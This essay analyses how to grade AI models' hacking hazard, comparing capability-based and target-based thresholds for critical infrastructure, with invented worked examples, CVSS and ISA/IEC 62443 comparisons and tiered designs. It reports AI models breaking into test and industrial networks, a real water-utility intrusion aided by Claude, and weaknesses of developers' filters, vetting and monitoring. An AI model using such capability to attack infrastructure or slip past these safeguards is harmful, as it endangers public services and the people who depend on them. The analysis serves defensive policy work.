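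Booz Allen, the consulting firm that published the index of hacking scores, went furthest in testing whether AI models can carry out an attack. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios in the firm's isolated laboratory. Starting from a compromise at the edge of the network, they reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. They navigated unfamiliar systems, adapted when blocked, and moved physical equipment.

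An update to Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* reports a similar result on an ordinary network, where Claude Opus 5 gained full administrative control in every attempt across both scenarios. Complete success on both kinds of network fits the carry-over hypothesis, but without any variation in the results, we can't tell how closely the two skills are linked. Given Booz Allen's commercial interest, an independent repeat of the laboratory test would be valuable.

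I expect a strong general hacking score to be a good warning sign that a model can reach and operate industrial equipment, even without an industrial test. A weak score is weaker evidence that it can't, because Frenos found large differences among models and many industrial devices are easy to get into.

### From the laboratory to a working plant

A working plant has people watching it, but AISI says its ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and models were not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. An exercise by the US cybersecurity agency CISA shows how much defenders can matter. Its human testers got initial access to a water facility and a government organization. The water facility quickly isolated and shut down the intrusion, while the government organization failed to act on its security alerts, according to *Water sector passes, government sector fails*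 (Starks, 2026). This was one facility facing human attackers, but a range without defenders would not have shown the difference between the two organizations.

A researcher can also reset a laboratory network or buy another controller after a failed attempt, whereas a wrong command in a plant may alert the operators and end the attack. In that respect, laboratory results overstate the danger. But Sabin notes that industrial systems can be sensitive to unexpected traffic and commands, so even an unsuccessful attack could disrupt essential services. A capability test would give that attempt a score of zero, so an error-prone model could be more dangerous to a plant than its score suggests.

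Testers can't easily close this gap, because utilities don't want an AI model experimenting on the pumps that supply a town. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review from the Australian research agency CSIRO, describes a broader mismatch between AI security research and infrastructure. Researchers often assume a controlled environment that they can study offline, but operators have to keep old equipment running continuously and can rarely test it. The review mostly covers AI that operators install themselves, but the same constraints apply to anyone who wants to test an attack.

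### How long the water stays off

Suppose a model helps an attacker disable the controllers at a water plant serving 50,000 people. The harm depends on how long repairs take and how long staff can run the plant by hand. If manual operation fully replaces the controllers while it lasts, the outage lasts for the repair time minus the manual operation time, or zero if staff can keep going until the repairs are done. The table applies this to three invented plants.

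| Plant | Repair time | Manual operation | Outage | Person-days without water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 days | 2 days | 8 days | 400,000 |
| B | 5 days | 2 days | 3 days | 150,000 |
| C | 10 days | 10 days | None | 0 |

The attack and the model's score on any hacking test are the same in all three cases. Halving the repair time, from plant A to plant B, cuts the outage by more than half. A real calculation would also need to include stored water, partial service and the danger of contamination.

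The limited evidence on manual operation isn't encouraging. The Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, cites a survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organizations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours (The IT Nerd, 2026, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*). Some of the other 85% might be able to keep part of their service going for longer.

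Repair times are even less certain. In POWER Magazine's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* (2026), Siemens Energy, which supplies the industry, contrasts the 15 minutes AI can take to exploit a vulnerability with the months utilities take to recover. A recovery that takes months need not leave customers without power for that long. Ukraine's power companies restored supplies within hours in 2015. But at the Israeli food plant, the replacement compressors didn't match the originals, so engineers had to rework the whole refrigeration system, according to Help Net Security. A compatible spare would probably have shortened the repair, however skilled the attacker was.

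Several plants may also need the same repair crew. Suppose an attacker disables two plants like B on the same day, and only one crew can fix them. The first plant is back after five days and the second after ten, so their outages last three and eight days. The total is 11 days, compared with six if the crew had finished the first repair before the second attack. If a model lets one person attack many plants at once, the harm can therefore grow faster than the number of plants attacked.

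Failures can also spread to other services. A power cut may stop water pumps, and a hospital without water may have to send patients elsewhere. A US government advisory in August 2026 warned that attacks on poorly protected controllers could cause anything from downtime to safety incidents and cascading effects across connected systems, depending on the circumstances (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools*). Thapa and colleagues add that shared software and suppliers can connect organizations with no physical link between them.

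### Who could calculate the damage

Estimating these consequences would take three kinds of non-AI model. An engineering simulation would show how a false command affects pressure, temperature or water quality, and whether a separate safety device would stop it. A repair model would cover staff, spare parts and manual operation. A dependency map, which Thapa and colleagues recommend as a defense against spreading failures, would show which other services depend on the failed one. Because many inputs are uncertain, analysts would have to run the calculation with a range of values and report a range of outcomes.

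No single organization is likely to have all the data needed to estimate the harm from a cyberattack on power or water systems. A utility knows its equipment, its staffing and which valves its employees can turn by hand. Manufacturers know how long it takes to deliver a replacement controller, and hospitals know how many days of generator fuel they have. An AI developer knows what its model can do on a test network.

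Utilities also have a good reason not to publish their part. A list of water plants that couldn't last two days without their controllers would help defenders decide where to spend money, but it would also help attackers choose targets. A government agency could collect the information in confidence and give developers only broad results, such as how many people would probably lose water for more than a week if a certain type of controller failed.

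Some of the data may not exist yet. A utility whose staff have never run the plant by hand for three days can only estimate whether they could. A practice run would give the agency better data than another survey.

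## Does the defensive value of hacking skill undermine either method?

Defenders use many of the same skills as attackers. That is a good argument against restricting every model with a high hazard grade, but it doesn't make either grading method wrong, because a grade measures only how much harm a model could do. The defensive value of these skills does affect how much weight a target should get, since some defenders can fix a flaw within days and others have to wait months.

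### The dual-use objection

Fixing a flaw and exploiting it both start with finding it. A capability-based grader who tests whether a model can find zero-days is therefore also testing whether it could help a hospital fix its software. The better the model does, the higher its hazard grade, and the more likely its developer is to withhold it from the hospital. In *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum told a US House subcommittee that small operators in water, energy and healthcare are particularly exposed. He said one of the best responses is to give defenders advanced hacking abilities first.

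A threshold that covered writing exploits but not patches would not fully separate attack from defense, because defenders often need exploits too. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week search of the institute's own cloud systems, using a test copy of its research platform that contained no real data. The team assumed that the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access.

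In one approach, a model only read the source code. This took the least effort to set up and produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many of the flaws were minor or impossible to exploit. Sorting through the reports took so much of the most experienced engineers' time that this approach became the most labor-intensive. In the other two approaches, models attacked the test copy, either by themselves or with a security researcher approving each action. Both found a five-step route from one user's account to other users' data, which AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed.

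One model found the route for less than £150. The whole project cost less than £1,000 in model time, not counting staff. AISI fixed the faults and also learned that a basic commercial alarm system had detected none of the models' activity, while a more advanced one had detected some. The models had to chain several techniques into one attack, a skill AISI compares to what its cyber ranges test. They were useful to AISI because they had the same skill that earns a high hazard grade.

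Restrictions can also hinder honest users more than criminals. Meserole warns that when someone trains a new model on a stronger model's answers and releases it openly, the new model picks up the abilities without the safeguards. Criminals can download it right away, while a hospital that follows the rules has to wait for approval.

Defenders who relied on Anthropic's strongest models lost them in June 2026. The White House had ordered a ban on foreign nationals using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic responded by suspending both models for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration across the cybersecurity and technology industries. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Fable 5, the version for the general public, was back worldwide by early July. The order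 restricted access by nationality rather than by hazard, but a hazard threshold that cut off every user would cause the same problem for defenders.

### A high grade is not a ban

The objection is much weaker if crossing a threshold leads to controlled access. OpenAI put GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained for security work, in the same tier, High. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that Sol complied with 1.5% of requests for advanced hacking help and the Cyber version with 95.0%. Sol is on general sale, while only approved customers can use the Cyber version. Even Astra, in the Critical tier, is on general sale with its standard safeguards.

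A developer can also keep the model to itself and share its results. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic thinks direct, unrestricted access carries the most risk, and that the risk drops sharply when users receive something specific and defensive, such as a patch. In October 2026 Anthropic began offering free scans to open-source projects. The scan reports include suggested patches but may contain mistakes, according to *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* (Johnson, 2026). Judging by AISI's false alarms, the volunteers who run these projects could spend a lot of time checking the reports.

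Another reply is that a hazard grade doesn't measure whether a model does more harm than good. Hospitals lock up morphine because it can be misused, even though it is a useful medicine. This is correct, but a developer deciding whether to release a model has to weigh its harms against its benefits, which a hazard grade leaves out.

Anthropic thinks finding flaws usually helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders gain more from a responsible public report. It therefore lets Fable 5 find flaws that other widely available models can also find, and tries to stop it from finding flaws they can't. If many models can already find a flaw, attackers gain little from one more, so there is little reason to deny defenders the help. But defenders have no other way to find the flaws that only the strongest model can find, so the rule withholds some of the model's most valuable defensive work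 unless vetted defenders can get it through another route.

Defenders without the strongest model can still accomplish a lot. Every model AISI tried found something worth fixing. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than the general-purpose Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits, but worse at a task that combined finding flaws with writing useful reports. OpenAI thinks it did worse because its reports were sometimes too short.

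### Attacking one's own water plant

Target-based grading may avoid this objection. Millions of programmers have a good reason to look for flaws in software, but hardly anyone has a good reason to attack a water plant. A threshold based on help with such attacks should therefore hinder defenders very little.

The people who run water plants have a good reason to test attacks on them. In summer 2025, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, used Anthropic's Claude to attack a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. They were trying to reproduce known attacks, not find new flaws. After an attack on one organization, other defenders usually get only a written description of it, and somebody has to rebuild the attack before they can check whether their own defenses would stop it. PNNL's system, ALOHA, turns the description into a working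 attack and runs it against an isolated copy of the target. The defenders strengthen whatever failed, and then ALOHA attacks again.

PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) reports that ALOHA rebuilt an attack with more than 100 steps in three hours. Doing this by hand can take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars, so a company that has paid for it has little incentive to share the result. AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, reports that the researchers also gave ALOHA a leaked criminal manual of 30 to 40 pages. Someone had earlier spent 20 to 30 days turning the manual into working attacks, and ALOHA did it in about an hour.

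Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* notes that the plant test used Claude Sonnet 4, which is no longer one of the company's leading models, so a newer one would probably do better. But the three-hour figure measures only speed. Neither PNNL nor Anthropic reported how many weaknesses the defenders fixed or how much harder the plant became to attack. The comparison with weeks of human work is based on PNNL's estimate rather than a timed trial. The researchers had also given Claude a harness with ready-made tools.

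The objection also applies to target-based grading. A target-based grader would have to give this system a high grade, because it carried out a long attack on a vital target and an attacker could give it the same written descriptions.

The objection that hacking skill has defensive value applies less often to grading by target. Suppose that in one month a developer receives 100,000 honest requests to find flaws in ordinary software and 100 malicious ones, along with 200 honest requests to attack industrial equipment and 20 malicious ones. Blocking all the software requests would turn away 1,000 honest users for each malicious one, compared with ten for the industrial requests. The developer could also verify the identities of 200 plant operators by phone, which it couldn't do for 100,000 programmers. But each operator it turned away might be protecting a town's water supply.

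### Bringing the target back in

Anthropic and OpenAI grade their models mainly by capability, but consider the target when deciding what a particular user may do. Anthropic sorts requests to Fable 5 into four groups and uses software filters to try to tell them apart.

| Group | Examples | What Fable 5's filters should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Sabotaging physical processes, ransomware | Block everything |
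| High-risk dual use | Testing a company's defenses by breaking in, assessing industrial control systems, finding flaws that other models can't | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Writing secure code, installing patches, investigating an attack | Allow, apart from mistaken blocks |

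Anthropic defines most of its examples by task, but some depend on the target. Its ban on physical sabotage names power, water, oil and gas, transportation and medical devices. It also counts security assessments of industrial control systems, core telephone equipment and payment systems as high-risk. A pump controller flaw that any scanner could find seems to be high-risk because of the target and low-risk because of the task, and Anthropic doesn't say which would take precedence.

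These rules mean that Fable 5 should refuse to help a plant operator test the plant's own controllers. The operator would have to apply to a separate program for vetted security professionals. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the program's three tiers of access. Large business customers can apply for any tier, but customers on Anthropic's Team plan, which might include a small utility, are eligible for only one.

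OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has two levels above ordinary use. Blue covers defensive work such as reviewing code and investigating attacks, while Red also covers authorized break-ins. OpenAI loosens Astra's safeguards only for Red customers, and only organizations can apply for Red. GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's newest specialized model, requires additional approval. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, reports that OpenAI initially limited the model to a few customers because of concern that it could supercharge attacks.

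The two companies take the target into account differently. Daybreak customers may test only systems that they own, operate or have explicit permission to test, so this rule depends on who owns the target. An approved tester may break into a hospital's network with the hospital's permission, but may not deface a chess club's website without the club's. Anthropic's ban on physical sabotage depends instead on what the target does. Neither rule can replace the other, because permission doesn't make an attack on a working water plant safe, and a ban on physical sabotage doesn't protect the owners of unimportant websites.

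A target's importance also affects which defenders get the best tools first. OpenAI initially offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to people protecting critical infrastructure, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to Mythos, began with about 50 participants, mostly technology companies. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that the new members included power, water, healthcare and communications companies. A list of vital targets can therefore also be used to choose which defenders to help.

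This gives AI companies a good deal of power over who is well defended, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out. Two utilities that serve the same number of people may have very different tools because only one had someone with time to fill in the application.

### Requests that hide their target

A filter can check what a user asks for but often can't determine where the user will apply the answer. Suppose someone asks a model to look for flaws in a program that lets employees log in from home. A furniture retailer and a pumping station may both run that program, and the request doesn't need to mention either.

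In the attack on the Monterrey water utility, for example, the attacker's main script had 49 parts, all for ordinary hacking tasks such as exploring a network, according to Dragos. None of these tasks was specific to water. A rule against attacking water systems would hardly have applied until Claude identified the gateway to the industrial equipment, whereas a rule against breaking into other people's networks would have applied from the beginning, whoever the victim was.

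In PNNL's experiment, the researchers asked for an attack on a water plant, but the plant was a simulation that they were entitled to attack. A filter that relied on named targets could block PNNL and miss an attacker who never mentioned water.

Vetting users avoids some of these mistakes by focusing on who is asking rather than on what they ask for. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as OpenAI's general direction. In one OpenAI demonstration, a user asked for help testing an attack on a live website without offering evidence that they owned it. GPT-5.5 with the ordinary level of trusted access offered only defensive help, while GPT-5.5-Cyber prepared the attack and tried it on a practice system. The website was the same in both cases, so the difference must have come from the access level.

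Approved users can still lie about having permission, and criminals can steal their accounts. OpenAI asks customers for legal attestations, monitors what they do and forbids them to resell access. Individuals who use Daybreak also need a physical security key to log in. Attestations are only promises, so they restrain a security company with a reputation to protect more than a thief using its account.

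Monitoring is also difficult, because people hired to break into systems normally do things that look malicious. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, by the security practitioner Helton, compares Anthropic's vetting program to banks' checks on their customers. A bank learns what a customer normally does and looks for departures from it. Someone monitoring professional hackers would have to pick out an unauthorized break-in from the authorized ones.

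### How long a fix takes

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. In October, when Anthropic (2026) launched a long-term program to help defenders, it said that flaws were easier than ever to find but that the risk of cyberattacks hadn't yet fallen enough. How much a defender gains from AI therefore depends on how quickly the defender can fix the flaws it finds.

Web browsers are close to the best case for defensive use of hacking skill. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in Chrome's V8 component and reported them to Google, which issued a fix. Most browsers download fixes automatically, so they can reach most users within days.

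Industrial equipment takes much longer to patch. Engineers often can't update a controller while it is running a pump or a turbine, so they wait for a planned shutdown, which may come only once a year. They may also want the manufacturer to test the update first, because a bad one could stop the plant just as an attack could. Anthropic notes that attackers can sometimes work out how to exploit a flaw by studying the patch, so publishing a fix can help them while the equipment is still unpatched.

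The table shows how long two invented systems would be exposed after a patch came out, depending on how quickly attackers could turn it into an exploit.

| System | Fix installed after | Exposure if attackers need 30 days | Exposure if attackers need 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web browser | 3 days | None | 2 days |
| Plant with its next shutdown 180 days away | 180 days | 150 days | 179 days |

Faster attackers add two days of exposure for the browser's users and 29 days for the plant. AI could also help the manufacturer write the patch sooner, but the plant would install it no earlier, because it has to wait for a shutdown.

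The delay also weakens the case for giving defenders a head start. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a limited "defender's window" before advanced hacking abilities become widely available. If that window lasts six months, a browser maker can ship dozens of fixes in that time, but a plant whose next shutdown is eight months away can't install any fix that requires one.

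Some weaknesses don't need a patch. Staff can usually change a default password or take a controller off the open internet without waiting for a shutdown, and either step would have made the attack on Aliquippa's water authority much harder. Network companies can also block some attacks before they reach an unpatched machine. For weaknesses like these, defenders are short of skilled people. AISI needed its most experienced engineers to tell real flaws from false alarms, and a small water utility may not employ anyone who could do that.

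AI companies have begun to pay for some of this help. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidized access, training and technical support for people protecting essential services. Anthropic sends engineers to work alongside defenders of OT, and Johnson reports that the company has offered models and technical support to more than half of US states. But Anthropic says critical infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix".

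A target-based list of vital systems should take into account how long their owners need to fix a known flaw, as well as how much harm their failure would do. A payment network and a water plant might be equally important, but if the network can install patches in three days and the plant needs a year, the same model helps the network's defenders far more. The dual-use objection is then much weaker for the plant than for the network, which is a reason to grade help with attacking the plant more strictly. Capability-based grading can't make this distinction, because finding the flaw may be equally hard in both cases.

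Patching speed also affects how much a delayed release would help. If a developer held back a model for six weeks and gave defenders early access, browser makers could probably fix the flaws it found and get the fixes to most users. Among plants that shut down once a year, only about one in nine would do so in that time, assuming shutdowns are spread evenly over the year.

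## How can the two methods be combined in tiers?

A tier can depend on both how hard a task a model can perform and how much harm would result if its targets failed. Requiring both high capability and high potential harm puts far fewer models in the strict tiers than accepting either one. Security engineers already combine difficulty with consequence in a scoring system for software flaws and in a standard for industrial sites.

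### Scoring a flaw

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws from 0 to 10. FIRST, a nonprofit that supports computer security response teams, maintains it. The base score adds two numbers, one for how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw and one for how much that would harm the system. An organization that runs the software can then adjust the score to reflect how much the organization depends on that system.

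Suppose a flaw lets someone on the internet crash a server without logging in or tricking an employee. The attacker can't read or change any data, and the attack works only under conditions the attacker doesn't control. In CVSS notation this is AV:N/AC:H/PR:N/UI:N/S:U/C:N/I:N/A:H. The formula in FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document* gives it 2.22 points for ease of exploitation and 3.60 for impact. The total is 5.82, which rounds up to 5.9.

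If losing the server would have only a limited effect, the organization halves the impact points and the score falls to 4.1. If the loss would be catastrophic, it multiplies them by 1.5 and the score rises to 7.7. The table compares these scores with those for an otherwise identical flaw where the attack works every time.

| Effect of losing the server | Harder to exploit | Easier to exploit |
|---|---|---|
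| Limited | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| Serious | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| Catastrophic | 7.7 | 9.3 |

The target affects the CVSS score more than the attack's difficulty does here. Going from a limited to a catastrophic effect adds 3.6 points, while making the attack easier adds 1.6. But a developer couldn't use these numbers to grade a model, because CVSS gives easier attacks higher scores. A pump controller that gives full control to anyone with the factory password would score 9.8 if the scorer doesn't count the password as an obstacle. A capability-based grader would place a model near the bottom of the scale if this were the hardest attack it could carry out. Both methods are reasonable, since more attackers can exploit an easy flaw and a highly skilled model can attack more systems.

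The formula also cannot distinguish a serious loss of the controller from a catastrophic one. Full control already earns the maximum for impact, so the score is 9.8 in both cases. A scale for AI models with the same kind of ceiling would fail to separate the worst outcomes, which a strict tier is for, from serious ones.

CVSS sensibly divides the work between whoever maintains the software, who usually sets the base score, and each user, who adjusts it because only the user knows what the system does. An AI developer is in a similar position to the maintainer, because it can test its model but lacks much of the data on consequences.

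Many people see only the unadjusted score. The US National Vulnerability Database publishes base scores and leaves users to adjust them for particular organizations, according to its *Vulnerability Metrics* page. SecurityWeek reported that even before version 3.1 of the scoring system, specialists in healthcare and industrial systems complained that the scores could mislead because they left out factors specific to those fields. A published capability grade could mislead people in the same way if nobody adjusted it for particular targets.

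FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) assumes that losing the system would be catastrophic unless an organization makes the adjustment, whereas version 3.1 assumes that it would be serious. In version 4.0, the adjustment can therefore only lower a score. Version 4.0 also scores harm to other systems separately from harm to the flawed one, and lets an organization record that an attack could predictably injure people.

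A cautious AI developer could assume that a vital system is within a model's reach until someone shows otherwise. That would put many models in a strict tier at first, but it would give developers and utilities a reason to share the missing information.

### Protecting an industrial site

ISA/IEC 62443 is a series of standards for securing operational technology (OT). Its security levels describe the attacker that a site's defenses should stop. ISAGCA's *Security of Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, a guide to the series, defines four:

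| Level | Attacker's means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental violations | — | — | — |
| 2 | Simple | Low | General | Low |
| 3 | Sophisticated | Moderate | Industrial | Moderate |
| 4 | Sophisticated | Extended | Industrial | High |

The owner of a site considers consequences when choosing a level. The owner divides the site into zones of equipment with similar security needs, assesses the risk to each zone, and sets a target level for each. A water company might choose Level 2 for the screens in its visitor center and Level 4 for the equipment that adds chlorine. The standard doesn't require a particular method of risk assessment. ISA (2020), the automation society that helps develop the series, says this is because sites face different risks and their owners tolerate different amounts of risk.

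The standard therefore keeps the attacker's ability separate from the consequences of an attack until someone has to make a decision. An AI developer could report that its model lets a person with general skills attack like a Level 3 intruder, without knowing anything about chlorine. A utility whose chlorine equipment can withstand only Level 2 attackers would then know that the equipment was vulnerable.

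There are some obstacles to using the levels this way. Dragos' *Understanding ISA/IEC 62443* points out that they are qualitative, unlike the numerical risk reductions that safety engineers use. A developer would therefore still need tests that correspond to each level. The levels also assume that an attacker's means, skill and motivation rise together. A model might use sophisticated means without any industrial skill, which puts it somewhere between Levels 2 and 3. Someone with little motivation might also attempt a sophisticated attack if a model did most of the work.

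A site's target level may also differ from its achieved level, which the standard measures separately. If a government used target levels to decide which plants a model endangered, it would miss any plant that had set a high target but never met it.

### Four designs

The simplest way to combine the two methods is to require both conditions, so that a model reaches the strict tier only if it can perform a hard task and could also do severe damage. One half of OpenAI's Critical threshold works this way if "critical systems" means infrastructure, because the systems must also be hardened, which makes them difficult to attack.

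This design needs the most evidence before a developer acts, because the developer has to establish both conditions. Clearing a model is easy, since the developer only has to show that one condition fails. The design produces few false alarms, because a model that can hack a games console but nothing more important stays in a lower tier. However, a model that can break into every water plant that uses a default password also stays in a lower tier.

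The number of easy attacks the design misses depends on where the developer sets the two bars. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* quotes a threshold from G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, for models that automate powerful attacks "against unsecured or secured targets" in a way that could cause critical damage. Because G42 includes unsecured targets, a model that attacked badly defended water plants could meet the threshold if G42 considered the attacks powerful.

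The opposite design puts a model in the strict tier if it meets either condition. Magic, the coding start-up, comes close to this. A model meets its threshold if it cuts tenfold what an expert attacker pays to find zero-days or to break critical infrastructure. A model also meets it by giving a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million worth of computing a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. A model could therefore qualify through its skill at finding flaws or its effect on critical infrastructure.

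With this design, strong evidence on one condition is enough for the developer to act, but clearing a model takes evidence on both, so the likely error is a false alarm. If any successful attack on a vital system could trigger the threshold, it would cover almost every capable model, because some vital systems have almost no defenses. Magic partly avoids this by requiring a tenfold saving for experts. An expert can already log in to a pump controller with a default password at almost no cost, so a model can't save them much.

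Requiring a model to meet both conditions wrongly flags fewer safe models than accepting either one, but it also misses more dangerous models. Suppose a developer has one test for each condition, each test correctly flags 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, and the tests err independently. Requiring both flags would identify 64% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 1% of safe ones. Accepting either flag would raise those figures to 96% and 19%. The differences would probably be smaller in practice because the tests would share some mistakes. For example, a poor harness lowers a model's score on both.

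The third design uses a capability threshold to decide which models get tested on vital targets. A developer might test every model on an office network and only the best ones on simulated pumps and breakers. This saves a lot of money if the industrial test takes a month and most models fail the office test. The Frontier Model Forum's two-step thresholds have the same structure, although the second step is usually to assess whether safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable.

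Meta's framework is another starting point because it pairs each outcome with the ability that would enable it. For the takeover of a well-protected company network, that ability is solving complex capture-the-flag challenges as reliably as a professional. Meta could run these challenges first and give a more realistic test only to models that pass.

Testing in stages can miss models that are good at industrial attacks, because a model that fails the general hacking test never takes the industrial one. Frenos found large differences in how well models plan industrial attacks, so a model that is mediocre at general hacking might be unusually good at attacking industrial equipment. A low threshold on the first test would reduce this problem, but the developer would have to run more industrial tests. Giving the industrial test to a few randomly chosen models that failed the first would show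 how often the developer was missing a capable one.

The last design is a grid of capability against consequence, with a tier for each cell. It can put an easy attack on a vital system in a strict tier and a hard attack on a minor system in a middle tier. A "both" rule or an "either" rule can't do that, because each has only two outcomes, yes or no. Part 3-2 of the industrial standard includes similar grids, called risk matrices, as examples of how an owner might assess a site.

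A grid needs the most evidence overall, because graders must place every model on both scales. A small disagreement near a boundary can also change a model's tier. The consequence scale is particularly hard to define. The UK's National Risk Register puts figures on its top category, but the US emergency agency FEMA, quoted by the Frontier Model Forum, describes a catastrophe as causing "extraordinary levels" of casualties, damage or disruption. Without figures, graders could disagree about which incidents meet that description.

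### Three models and three targets

An invented example shows how the designs sort the same models. A country has three kinds of vital system. Each withstands a certain number of expert-hours of attack, which is the time a skilled person would need to break in and cause the loss shown. Losses are in arbitrary units.

| System | Hours it withstands | Loss if the attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Water utility | 2 | 5 |
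| Hospital | 20 | 20 |
| Grid control center | 200 | 100 |

Model A can complete tasks that would take an expert up to 8 hours. Models B and C can complete tasks that would take up to 40 hours, but C lacks the industrial knowledge needed to attack water utilities and the grid. If an attacker tries one system of each kind, they can reach only the water utility with A, for a loss of 5. With B they can reach the water utility and the hospital, for a loss of 25. With C they can reach only the hospital, for a loss of 20.

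Summing the losses distinguishes all three models. A grade based only on hours would put B and C in the same tier, although B can do a quarter more damage. A grade based only on whether a model "can attack critical infrastructure" would be the same for all three, because each can reach at least one vital system.

A capability-based grader could also separate B from C by adding a test on industrial equipment. But it would choose that test over one on, say, games consoles because water and power matter, so it would be using information about targets.

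The next table applies the four designs, with a capability threshold of 16 hours and a consequence threshold of 5 units of reachable loss.

| Design | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both conditions | Lower tier | Strict tier | Strict tier |
| Either condition | Strict tier | Strict tier | Strict tier |
| Capability first, then tests on vital targets | Not tested on them | Tested, loss of 25 | Tested, loss of 20 |
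| Grid | Low skill, loss of 5 | High skill, loss of 25 | High skill, loss of 20 |

Requiring both conditions or testing in stages would miss A's attack on the water utility. Accepting either condition catches the attack but can't show that B is more dangerous than A. The grid can separate all three models, but only if one of its boundaries falls between 20 and 25. If the boundaries were at 10 and 50, B and C would share a cell.

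### Changing the assumptions

The summed losses depend on the country, the attacker and the rule used to add them up. Each row below makes one change to the original example.

| Change | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 25 | 20 |
| Water utilities strengthen their defenses to 10 hours | 0 | 25 | 20 |
| Hospitals let their defenses slip to 6 hours | 25 | 25 | 20 |
| The attacker hits ten water utilities instead of one | 50 | 70 | 20 |
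| The attacker already knows industrial equipment | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| A better harness multiplies every model's hours by five | 25 | 125 | 20 |
| Only losses that existing tools can't cause count | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Only the largest single loss counts | 5 | 20 | 20 |

B has the highest figure in every row, or ties for it, because it can do everything A and C can. A grader can therefore rank B first without knowing anything about the country's hospitals or pumps. Ranking A and C requires that knowledge, because each can reach something the other can't. C is more dangerous in the original example, but A overtakes it if hospitals neglect their defenses or if one attacker can hit enough water utilities.

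This suggests that information about targets is most worth collecting when each model is better at some kinds of task, because a ranking by difficulty alone then depends on which tasks the grader happened to choose. If one model beats another at every kind of task, the grader already knows which is more dangerous, though not how strict its tier should be.

In the row with ten water utilities, the attacker still hits only one hospital. If the attacker hit ten of everything, the losses would be 50, 250 and 200, and the order would stay the same. So A overtakes C only if water utilities are easier to attack in large numbers than hospitals. That is plausible if many of the utilities share the same controller and password, but a grader would need evidence for it.

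A former plant engineer could supply the industrial knowledge that C lacks, which would make C as dangerous as B. A low grade for C is therefore safe only if the people likely to misuse it also lack that knowledge. Whoever sets a threshold should state whether the grader assumes a novice, an expert, or a model working by itself.

Counting only new losses also makes B and C equal. If existing tools can already break into the water utility, an attacker can use those tools against the utility and C against the hospital, so C's missing skill no longer matters. The new loss from A is zero, although the water utility is as exposed as before. A developer might reasonably decide that restricting A would achieve little, but a government shouldn't conclude that the utility is safe.

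The largest jump is in the harness row, where B goes from 25 to 125 because its 40 hours become 200, exactly enough for the grid control center. With 199 hours, B would have stayed at 25. No real model goes from certain failure to certain success because of one extra hour, so the jump comes from the cut-off.

Probabilities remove the jump. Suppose the three models have these chances of success:

| System | Loss | A | B | C |
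|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water utility | 5 | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| Hospital | 20 | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Grid control center | 100 | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Expected loss | | 8 | 21.5 | 12.5 |

Almost a quarter of B's expected loss now comes from the grid control center, which the original example treated as out of B's reach. Half of A's expected loss comes from the hospital, which the example also treated as out of A's reach. The models still rank in the same order, but a small increase in B's chance of success against the grid would now affect its grade before B became good at the attack.

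### From cut-offs to probabilities

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, which UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published in January 2026, argues for this kind of change. It criticizes developers for treating models above a threshold as risky and models below it as safe. Someone who knows only that a model is below the threshold can't tell whether it is close. The paper recommends estimating the chances of different outcomes and revising them as new evidence comes in.

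It also objects to words such as "meaningful", "material" and "significant", which developers often leave undefined. Suppose a model raises novices' success at breaking into a practice network from 10% to 15%. If the threshold is a "meaningful" increase, one evaluator could say the model meets it because 50% more novices succeed, while another could say it doesn't because 85% still fail.

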